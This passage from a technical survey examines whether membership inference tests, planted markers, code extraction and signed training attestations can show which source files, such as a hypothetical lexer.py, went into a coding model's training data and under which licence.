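Early studies reported good results, but often because the outside texts were newer than the training texts. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights and a public training set called the Pile. To avoid the earlier problem, they took the outside texts from a part of the Pile that Pythia's makers had held back, so both groups came from the same sources. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except GitHub code, where it was about 0.7.

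Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the weak results. The training sets are huge and the models usually go through them only about once, so each text leaves little trace. The texts that the makers held back from training also overlap with the training data. In the held-back GitHub files, an average of 76.9% of seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data.

Better tests might have found a stronger signal, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest known, the likelihood ratio attack. It works like this:

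1. Collect a pool of texts twice the size of the training set.
2. Train 128 reference models, each on a random half of the pool, so that about half of the models have seen any given text.
3. Compare the losses on that text between the models that saw it and the models that did not.
4. Check which group the tested model's loss resembles more.

The researchers trained over 4,000 models, each with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on web text. When they trained a model in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repetition made the test more accurate. Over ten passes through the same data, the AUC for one model rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

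For many individual training texts, the chance of a correct identification was close to 50% and varied widely between training runs. The same text could be identified correctly in one model and incorrectly in another that differed only in the order of its training data.

An outsider could not run this test on a large commercial model, because they would have to train more than a hundred models like it on a pool of data that includes the company's own training set. Hayes and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what tests that need less computation could achieve under similar conditions.

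Morris and colleagues also derived a formula for how well a simple loss test works as training sets grow. They checked it on a model with 1.56 billion weights and about seven training tokens per weight. The formula predicted a score of 0.55, where 0.5 means guessing, and the measured score was 0.546. The largest StarCoder2 model has about 61 training tokens per weight, so by this trend the test would score very close to guessing. However, the formula is based on 64-token passages, and a whole source file gives a tester more evidence.

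In *OLMo-Detect*, the most carefully controlled comparison so far, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion weights and fully public training data. They matched texts from outside the training data to training texts by vocabulary, and where possible by date and quality. They also removed any outside text if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. To check the matching, they had a program guess from the words alone which texts were training texts, and it did no better than chance.

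Two of the 18 tests tied for the highest average AUC, 0.68. One of them was also one of the simplest, which divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression. The average AUC across nearly all the tests was 0.56 for Python code and 0.59 for Java. The tests worked much better on school-level mathematics problems, so a good result on one kind of data is weak evidence of how well they will work on another.

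### Results on coding models

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, ran nine tests on eight coding models, including the two smaller StarCoder2 models. They took functions from The Stack and from the training data of another model family, DeepSeek-Coder. For comparison, they used functions from GitHub code written after January 2024, when all the training sets were already complete. These are the average results for Python, with the threshold in the last column set so that 5% of the outside functions passed:

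| Test | What it uses | AUC | Training functions identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The loss on the function | 0.612 | 10.6% |
| zlib | The loss, adjusted for compressed size | 0.589 | 9.5% |
| Min-30% | Only the 30% of tokens that the model found least likely | 0.608 | 10.3% |
| Min-30%++ | The same tokens, with adjusted probabilities | 0.595 | 11.5% |
| Reference | The difference from a smaller model in the same family | 0.583 | 14.0% |
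| Neighbor | The difference from slightly altered versions | 0.574 | 9.0% |
| ReCaLL | The change in loss when newer code comes first | 0.796 | 28.1% |
| CodeMI | Small imitation models | 0.511 | 0.0% |
| AdvPrompt-MIA | Completions after harmless changes to the prompt | 0.565 | 9.0% |

Random guessing would identify 5% of the training files. If the owner of `parsetree` initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model's maker used `lexer.py`, and the file passes the perplexity test at this threshold, that chance rises to about 68%. If the file fails, the owner learns very little, because the test misses nearly nine out of ten training files. Running the same test on all of World of Code would return about 62 million training files along with 1.3 billion others.

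CodeMI did poorly partly because it trains small models to imitate the model under test. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) explains that small imitations often fail to behave like large coding models, and that large imitations cost too much to train.

ReCaLL seems to do much better, but the dates of the code probably explain much of its advantage. The test puts several outside functions, also written after January 2024, in front of the one it is checking. Li and colleagues found that these added functions shared more text with the other outside functions than with the training functions. The test may therefore partly detect whether a function is new rather than whether the model's maker used it.

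The age of the code affects the other tests too. When Li and colleagues replaced the outside functions with code from 2026, the AUC of the perplexity test rose from 0.578 to 0.738, although the models and the training functions had not changed. The test also separated the two groups of functions better on CodeLlama 13B (0.653) than on StarCoder2 7B (0.608), even though the CodeLlama documentation does not show that Meta trained the models on either source of training functions. At least some of what the test detects must be a difference between older and newer code.

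Small edits can also hide a training file. On StarCoder2 7B, reformatting the training functions barely changed the perplexity test's AUC, but renaming their variables lowered it from 0.608 to 0.548. Rewriting up to half of the lines without changing what the code did lowered it to 0.483, slightly worse than guessing.

### Why a positive test does not prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a much more accurate test would have a problem as evidence. Suppose the owner of `parsetree` finds that a company's model has a very low loss on `lexer.py`. To convince a judge, the owner must show that this result would be unlikely if the company had not trained the model on the file, which requires knowing the test's false-positive rate.

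The false-positive rate here is the chance that the model would still have passed the test if the company had trained it without `lexer.py`. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model many times without the file. The file's owner cannot do this, because they do not know the rest of the training data or the exact training method and could not afford the training.

Researchers have proposed several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues object to each of them. The most common substitute is files written after the company collected its data, since the model cannot have seen them. But newer files differ from older ones in other ways. Duan and colleagues chose thresholds that gave 1% false positives on newer articles. The same thresholds gave between 2.5% and 10.3% on texts from the same period as the training data but not included in it. An owner who relied on the newer articles could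 therefore understate the risk of a false accusation by a factor of ten.

Comparing files from just before and just after the company's cut-off date reduces this difference. However, the comparison does not show whether older files were in the training data, and companies do not always state the date accurately. The company may also have copied GitHub months before its official cut-off, in which case none of the files from just before the date were in the training data.

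Another proposal is to test whether the model predicts the published file much better than earlier drafts that its author never released. If it does, the author could argue that the company must have trained on the file. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical counterexample in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and the unused alternative was "Leo Osborne". A model trained on the web without the books would still predict "Harry Potter" better, because so many other pages mention him.

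Code has the same problem. If the company left out `parsetree` but included `gridmath`, its model learned `lexer.py` from the copy in `gridmath`. Tutorials and forum answers may quote the file too. The model would then have a lower loss on the published version than on any unpublished draft, even though the company never trained on the owner's repository.

Testing thousands of an owner's files together strengthens a weak signal, but the owner still needs comparison files that the company was equally likely to use in training. If the two groups differ in age or style, adding more files only makes a wrong conclusion look more certain.

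Despite the argument of Zhang and colleagues, these tests may still help an owner decide which models to investigate further. A researcher can measure the tests' error rates on a model with public training data, as Shi and colleagues did, but those rates may not hold for another company's model. The model with public data doesn't need a test, because anyone can look up the file in that data.

### Planted markers

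Zhang and colleagues accept a test that the owner prepares before publishing the file. Suppose the owner of `parsetree` wants to mark the next version of `lexer.py`:

1. They write down 1,000 random nine-digit numbers.
2. They draw one of the numbers at random and put it in a comment in the file.
3. They publish the file and keep the other 999 numbers secret.
4. When a company releases a model, they measure its loss on the comment with each of the 1,000 numbers and rank the results from lowest to highest.

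If the company did not train on the marked text, its model's ranking of the 1,000 numbers does not depend on which one was published. Each number had the same chance of being published, so the published number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first and a 1% chance of ranking in the first ten. In general, with N possible markers, if the owner accepts any of the first k ranks as evidence of training, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. The owner can calculate this rate without knowing the company's training data or training another model.

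The calculation depends on the marker being drawn at random and not affecting anything else on the web. A meaningless number in a comment is suitable because nobody has a reason to discuss it. The owner should also be able to prove that they fixed the list of candidates in advance, for example by depositing it with a third party. They also need to account for how many models they test. With a 1% false-positive rate, an owner who tests 100 models that were not trained on their data should expect to wrongly flag about one.

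A marker shows that the marked text was in the training data, but not necessarily that the company took it from the owner's repository. If the `gridmath` developers copy the new `lexer.py`, they copy the comment too, so the company could have taken it from their repository. The owner can tell their own copies apart by using a different marker in each place they publish the file, but they can't control what other people copy.

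Markers do not help with code that the owner published without one, which includes nearly everything in existing training sets. The model also has to memorise the number, which it may not do if the number appears only once in hundreds of billions of tokens. A company's filters may remove the number too, since a program that deletes access keys could mistake a long random string for one. A marker that ranks 500th is therefore not evidence that the company left the file out.

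The owner also needs the model's token probabilities to calculate the loss. Anyone can get these from downloadable weights, but a company that offers only a finished coding assistant may not provide them.

Watermarking extends the idea to a whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the author's software slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text tends to favour the same words, and the author can calculate how unlikely that would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which detection succeeded when only 5% of the training text carried a watermark. Watermarking source code would be harder, because an author can freely choose comments and variable names but not most other tokens.

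### Extracting memorised code

An owner whose code contains no marker can try to make the model reproduce the code. Zhang and colleagues consider a reproduced passage good evidence if it is long and distinctive and the prompt does not reveal it. A table of 200 unusual constants from `lexer.py` would be convincing because a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance, whereas a model could write the four-line `midpoint` function from the previous section without having trained on it.

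In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) tested whether StarCoder2 would reproduce its training data. They selected 1,000 passages of 300 tokens from the Java files in The Stack v2, gave the model up to 250 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They report retrieving 54.9% of the extractable data from the largest model.

This does not mean that StarCoder2 has memorised half of its training data, because the researchers used only passages with more than three duplicates there, and models memorise repeated text much more easily. A 250-token prompt also makes the next tokens much easier to predict. In Java, the next 50 tokens are sometimes routine code that a model could predict without having seen the file.

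Morris and colleagues found this effect in ordinary web text. They removed all duplicates, trained models on increasingly large sets of text, and asked them to complete passages from inside and outside the training set. With enough training data, the models succeeded almost as often on passages they had not seen as on those they had. They completed some passages correctly because the text was predictable, not because they had memorised it. A fair extraction test of code therefore needs a comparison with similar code that the model has not seen.

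A file may have been in a model's training data even if nobody can extract it from the model. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their strongest test rated most likely to be training data. Of these, 713 were in the training set, compared with about 500 expected from guessing, so training had left a trace in the weights. The researchers estimated that even the easiest of the 713 to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens, which is too many to be practical.

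Later training can also hide memorised code. After Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2 on 20,000 other Java files, the share of the original passages they could retrieve from the largest model fell from 54.9% to 23.5%. A bill of materials should still list the original files because they remain part of the model's training history, but an owner who tested only the fine-tuned version would be less likely to find them.

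Licence information was among the material that StarCoder2 was most likely to memorise, and it was the most likely to disappear after fine-tuning. The same MIT or Apache text appears in millions of files, so a model's ability to reproduce it does not show which code the licence covers.

### Why the weights do not show which copy was used

Suppose a test could show with certainty that the text of `lexer.py` was in the training data of `trio-coder`. The owner of `parsetree` would still want to know whether Example Lab took the file from `parsetree`, under the GPL, or from `gridmath`, where the project's licence is MIT. If the two copies are identical, no test of the weights can tell:

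1. The two files contain the same characters, so the software turns them into the same tokens.
2. The training program receives only the tokens. If everything else about the training is the same, it makes the same calculations and produces the same weights.
3. A test that examines only the model must then give the same result in both cases.

The argument holds however good the test is. Real training runs differ slightly because of random ordering and rounding, but these differences are unrelated to the licence. The argument also applies when one owner publishes a file under two licences, or when a company buys private permission to use a GPL file. In each case, the terms depend on how the company got the file, which the file does not record.

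A licence header is part of the file, so it changes the tokens. If the `gridmath` developers had deleted the GPL header, the two versions of `lexer.py` would differ and a test could in principle distinguish them, but the tests are not that precise. The header doesn't help to tell the versions apart if both have the same one. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often give a positive result for items that closely resemble a training item but were not in the training data. They conclude that a test can identify a group of similar items that a model has memorised, but can't reliably show which of them was in the training data.

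The argument also fails if the model's maker adds information about the source to the training text, as BigCode did for both generations of StarCoder. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that BigCode put the repository's name, the file's name and the number of stars in front of the code, each with a probability of 20%. For StarCoder2, according to Lozhkov and colleagues, BigCode raised the probability to 50% for repository names and file paths. It also grouped files from the same repository together, so the model would have seen the copy of `lexer.py` alongside other files from `gridmath`.

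A tester could give StarCoder2 the name `gridmath` followed by `lexer.py`, measure the loss, and then repeat the test with the name `parsetree`. A lower loss with `gridmath` would be some evidence that BigCode had used the `gridmath` copy. This test would have the same unknown false-positive rate as other membership tests, and the model might have learned to connect the name with the file from somewhere else, such as a discussion on GitHub.

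Even a correct answer would identify only the repository. BigCode did not add a licence field to the training text, so the tester would have to look up `gridmath`'s licence. They would find MIT, the same wrong label that would appear in BigCode's list.

### What the files around the weights show

Publishers usually release weights with a settings file, `config.json`, which the software needs to load the model. It lists the number of layers, the vocabulary size and other design details, and sometimes names the model that the publisher started from. For example, the file for a chatbot called rockchatbot contains `microsoft/DialoGPT-small`.

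*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) used these files to fill gaps in Hugging Face's records. Its method, SemFin, looks at which settings a file contains, ignoring their values, and at the tags on the model's page. It uses these to predict missing details such as the model's type, its licence, and how the publisher adapted it from an earlier model. The researchers developed SemFin with data from 317,133 models.

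The method works because publishers change the settings in regular ways when they adapt a model. They often remove general settings for generating text, such as `temperature`, and add settings for a particular task or for compressed weights. SemFin predicted the type of model correctly in 97.7% of cases. Using it to fill in missing licences increased the number of traceable licence chains between models from 60,965 to 131,356.

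SemFin predicts the licence of the model, not of its training data, and the prediction is only a guess based on similar models. If SemFin predicts Apache-2.0 for a model whose publisher has not chosen a licence, users still have no permission from the publisher. The prediction could help a publisher fill in a form, but an SBOM author should not enter it as a declared licence.

The name of the parent model is more useful for tracing training data. If the settings file of a company's coding assistant names StarCoder2, a reader can search BigCode's list for `lexer.py`. However, the publisher can delete or change that line, and the list does not cover code the company added in fine-tuning. If the parent model's maker never published a list, the reader learns only the parent model's name.

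## Training records made by a witness

A published list of training files is the developer's own statement. Outsiders can't check it against the weights, because tests on a model usually give only weak evidence about any one file. Several research groups have therefore proposed making the record during training, with a witness other than the developer. The witness can be a training platform, a chip or an auditor who repeats part of the work. The resulting record is an attestation, a signed statement that a process ran on stated inputs and gave a stated output.

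### AIBoMGen's training platform

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a platform that runs the training itself and writes the AI BOM. Developers can upload files and settings but can't run their own programs on it. If the platform supported language models and Example Lab used it to train `trio-coder`, the job would go like this:

1. Example Lab uploads the dataset, the starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data.
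2. A scheduler gives the job to a worker program, which downloads the files into an isolated container.
3. The worker runs one of the platform's approved training programs and records the software environment.
4. It computes a SHA-256 hash of each input and output, including the dataset and the trained model.
5. It writes the hashes into a file in the format of in-toto, a framework for signed records of the steps in a software supply chain, and signs the file with the platform's private key.
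6. It writes an AI BOM in CycloneDX format that refers to the in-toto file, signs that too, and stores everything.

Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures. A customer can hash the weights they received and confirm that this job produced them. A regulator with a copy of the `trio` dataset can hash it and confirm that the job used it.

If Example Lab uploads `trio` as one archive, the dataset hash has the same weakness as the one in the G7 elements. Example Lab would also have to provide a list of files, and someone with the archive would have to confirm that the list matches the archive's contents.

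Making the record took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training took 13 seconds or 231. The jobs differed in the number of passes through the data, which doesn't change the amount of data to hash. Recording a larger dataset would take longer. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects later changes to the files.

They tested it on one computer with a consumer graphics card. It handles only classification and regression jobs on tables and images, using the machine-learning library TensorFlow. They deliberately banned custom code because a developer's own program could bypass or falsify the recording. The ban would be a serious obstacle for makers of coding models, who usually write much of their own training software.

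The reader has to trust whoever runs the platform, because one key signs every record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

### TAIBOM, Atlas and AICert

TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials) relies on signatures from the suppliers of each part instead of a single platform. In *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2026), the signed entry for a dataset contains its hash, source address, access time and licence. Other signed entries link the dataset to the training code, the settings and the weights. If someone later swaps the dataset, its hash no longer matches the one in the signed entry.

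As with an ordinary SBOM, the signatures don't guarantee accuracy, and Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that readers must trust the dataset providers and the signing authorities. They also suggest signing only a sample of the blocks in very large datasets. That would be little help to the owner of `lexer.py`, because the sample might not include that file. A Merkle tree, described below, lets one signature cover every file, although someone still has to hash all the data.

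*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where the machine's operator can't read or alter a running program. The hardware can also sign a hash of that program. Atlas's software hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage, from data preparation to deployment. Each signed record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a reader can trace a model back through the stages. The records go into a log that accepts additions but no changes. The overhead stayed below 8% in tests that included fine-tuning BERT, an older language model.

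Atlas's prototype protects work on the main processor, but large models train on graphics processors (GPUs). *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that training a large model entirely inside a protected main processor is often impractical. Newer GPUs have their own protection. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) combine Intel's protected environment with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and report less than 11% overhead for common operations. Their system hashes each item as training reads it, so nobody can change the dataset on disk unnoticed after an initial check. However, they don't consider attacks by people with physical access to the machine, such as a developer that trains in its own data centre.

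AICert, from the company Mithril Security, ties a model's weights to hashes of the training code and data. It uses a TPM, a security chip that signs hashes of the software on a machine. Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* says that developers can use the tool to prove that a model "wasn't trained on copyrighted" data. The certificate alone can't prove this, because a hash doesn't show who owns a file. Someone still has to inspect the code and data, which is on AICert's list of limitations.

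| System | Who or what makes the record | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The training platform | The platform's operator |
| TAIBOM | The supplier of each part | Dataset providers and signing authorities |
| Atlas | Software in protected hardware | The chip maker, the operator of the log and those who check the records |
| AICert | Training software and a security chip | Mithril Security's software and the cloud provider, according to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* |

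### Replaying parts of the training

An auditor can also check a training run afterwards if the developer keeps enough of it to repeat. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a method based on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into one number, called a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
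2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The auditor recomputes the seed and tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it.
5. The auditor picks some segments, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results.

The seed makes it hard to invent a different dataset later that would lead to the same weights. If the developer changes one character in one file, the seed changes, and so does the order of all the data. The test in step 4 works because a model predicts data unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. The auditor needs about 1% of the data for this test. The seed and memorisation checks together take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any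 replayed segments.

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and also examined public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion. In one test, they secretly added GitHub code equal to 5% of a segment's data, and replaying the segment revealed the addition. But the method can miss small additions, so they say it can't yet detect copyright violations. This seriously limits its use to the owner of `parsetree`, who may be looking for a single file.

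Replaying a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights, even when the training record is accurate. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different GPUs use different orders. An auditor therefore has to accept small differences, even though a small amount of undeclared data could also cause them.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty by fixing the order of every sum. They trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, and anyone can repeat any step on a different kind of machine and get exactly the same bits. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Training ended after 89% of the dataset, but because the order is fixed, readers can work out which files the model was trained on.

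An undeclared file would almost certainly change the result of the step that used it, but an auditor would notice only by replaying that step. An auditor who replays a random 1% of the run's 80,957 steps has about a 1% chance of finding a file added in one step. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to share the work of replaying the whole run.

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that exactly repeatable training takes about five times as much computing time as ordinary optimised training. Their speed measurements imply nearly seven times as much when the system also hashes its state after every step, as it did in the released run. The extra computation limited them to a tenth of the training tokens used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and their model scored lower on average.

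*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies exact replay to fine-tuning by an outside company. The company seals a record of every step before it learns which steps the auditor will check. In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, the researchers planted three violations in a 100-step run. A random check of ten steps found one of them and stopped there. Exact repetition added 13% to 50% to the running time at this size. The auditor needs the same type of GPU and matching software.

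In their formula, the chance of detection also rises with the number of false steps. If an auditor checks ten of 200 steps at random, the chance of selecting a false one is 5% if one step is false and 41% if ten are.

In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the developer runs software alongside the training program. This software records hashes of the data and a fingerprint of the weights at every step, and occasionally replays a step. The signed record can show whether a text was in the training data, and the hashes also allow searches for fragments. Training a model with 2 billion weights took up to 1.19 times as long with this system. The fast version assumes that developers can't forge or alter a disguised program running on their own machines, though a determined developer has a strong reason to try.

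Cryptography could reduce this need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a calculation was correct without seeing its inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to tie a fine-tuned model to a dataset that stays private. Liu and Sharma think that proving every training step is usually too slow to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) produces a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in 131 seconds, but the proof covers only how the finished model performs on chosen texts, not its training history.

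### The largest runs so far

None of these projects has recorded the full training of a leading model:

| Project | Largest demonstration | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | Small TensorFlow jobs | About 0.4 seconds per job |
| Choi and colleagues | Training with 124 million weights; tests on checkpoints with 1 billion | 1.3% of training, plus replay |
| Liu and Sharma | Training with 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time |
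| Donaghy and colleagues | Full pre-training with 1.61 billion weights | About five times ordinary training |
| Xia and colleagues | Audit of fine-tuning with 7 billion weights | 13–50% more training time, plus replay |

OPEN-1B has about a tenth as many weights as the largest StarCoder2. A leading model already needs far more computing power than OPEN-1B, so a fivefold increase in cost would be much harder to accept.

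Checking can also take more computation than training. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the auditor trains a separate reference model, so verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining. The largest models tested had about 500,000 weights. *SciCheck* also notes that researchers have found ways to make false records pass an earlier replay method with less computation than honest training, so needing little computation is not enough to recommend a check.

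Choi and colleagues' method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which the makers of leading coding models also use. In this kind of training, a model writes programs and learns from their scores, so the data doesn't exist when the developer computes the seed.

### Answering questions about a private list

A developer who considers the full file list a trade secret can still prove whether a particular file is on it. One way is a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into a single hash called the root. Suppose Example Lab sorts the four entries for `trio` by file hash and combines them in pairs. `H` stands for the hash function, and `+` joins two hashes together:

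```text
1  18be…  gridmath/solve.py
2  5f93…  pocketlog/log.js
3  c07d…  gridmath/lexer.py
4  c07d…  parsetree/lexer.py

left  = H( H(entry 1) + H(entry 2) )
right = H( H(entry 3) + H(entry 4) )
root  = H( left + right )
```

Example Lab publishes only the root, for instance in its AI BOM. When the owner of `parsetree` asks about `lexer.py`, Example Lab sends entry 4, the hash of entry 3 and the value of `left`. The owner hashes entry 4, joins the result with the hash of entry 3 to get `right`, and joins `left` and `right` to get the root. If this root matches the published one, the entry was on the list when Example Lab published the root. To fake a proof, Example Lab would have to find different data with the same hash, which is not feasible with a function such as SHA-256.

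A proof for a list of four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling of the list adds one. The list of 583 million files that Jahanshahi and Mockus examined has between 2²⁹ and 2³⁰ entries, so 30 hashes are enough. At 32 bytes each, they take up 960 bytes.

Because the entries are sorted by hash, Example Lab can also prove that a file is absent. Suppose someone asks about a file whose hash begins with `7a20…`. It would have to come between `5f93…` and `c07d…`. Example Lab sends entries 2 and 3 with a proof of each one's position in the tree. The positions are adjacent, so the file cannot be between them. For the list of 583 million, the two proofs contain at most 60 hashes, or less than 2 kilobytes.

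Two adjacent entries can prove that a file is absent only if the whole list is sorted. Otherwise, the file could be elsewhere in the list. Someone who sees only those two entries can't tell whether the list is sorted, so an auditor or a trusted platform has to check the complete list or build the tree.

Each proof of absence also reveals two neighbouring entries. More importantly, someone could rebuild the list by asking about every file in a public archive. The developer would have to limit the number of questions or answer only people who can show they own the file.

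Both kinds of proof cover only exact copies. If the dataset included only a copy of `lexer.py` without its header, Example Lab could prove that the original was absent.

Merkle trees would work for today's largest training sets, because hashing takes little compute. But a tree's root only fixes the list of data, so the training record has to show that the model was trained on it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a simple ledger that records the root, the documents in each batch and a fingerprint of the weights, but doesn't prove that each step was calculated correctly. Choi and colleagues suggest computing their seed from a Merkle tree, so that a developer can show an auditor only the data needed for a check. Xia and colleagues' design includes a root for the dataset, but their prototype doesn't yet prove that a batch came from that dataset.

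### Wrong licences and data from outside the run

A perfect record of the training can still contain the wrong licences. About 12% of OPEN-1B's training mix comes from the files in The Stack v2 that BigCode labelled permissive. If these included the `gridmath` copy of `lexer.py`, an auditor could confirm bit for bit that the model was trained on it, and the MIT label would still be wrong. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest recording licences as verifiable fields in the AI BOM. Filling in those fields correctly would require the work on file histories described earlier.

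The witness may also fail to record where a file came from. If two sources hold identical copies of a file, neither the text that enters training nor the weights show which copy the developer used. To attest to the source, the witness must also observe the download. Atlas is designed to cover data preparation, while AIBoMGen covers only the training step.

Other data can enter before or after the recorded run. A developer who starts from an existing model can record the hash of its weights, but can't record what that model was trained on if its maker never kept a list. After the run, the developer might fine-tune the model on more code. A customer who downloads the new weights and hashes them would see that the hash doesn't match the record. Someone who uses the model through a website can't make this comparison because they never receive the weights.

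### Code that arrives through another model

The record is hardest to complete when the training data comes from another model. Suppose Example Lab asks another company's model to write 10,000 programs and trains a small model, `trio-mini`, on them. A witness can hash and list every program, but most of them have never been in a public repository, so searching Software Heritage for their hashes finds nothing.

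If the other model had memorised `lexer.py`, one of the 10,000 programs might be a version of it with renamed variables and no header. Example Lab could again prove that the original file was not on its list.

The same problem arises in distillation, where a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The student may learn from whole programs the teacher wrote or from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. In both cases, code the teacher was trained on can influence the student without the original file entering the student's training data.

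Example Lab could make the record more useful by naming the teacher, giving the hash of its weights, keeping the prompts and linking to the teacher's own training record. An SBOM records a library's dependencies in much the same way. The EU form calls for similar links, but only to summaries that don't list files. If the teacher's maker hasn't published a file list, readers can't trace the data any further. Even a complete list of the teacher's training files wouldn't show which of them influenced the programs it wrote for `trio-mini`.
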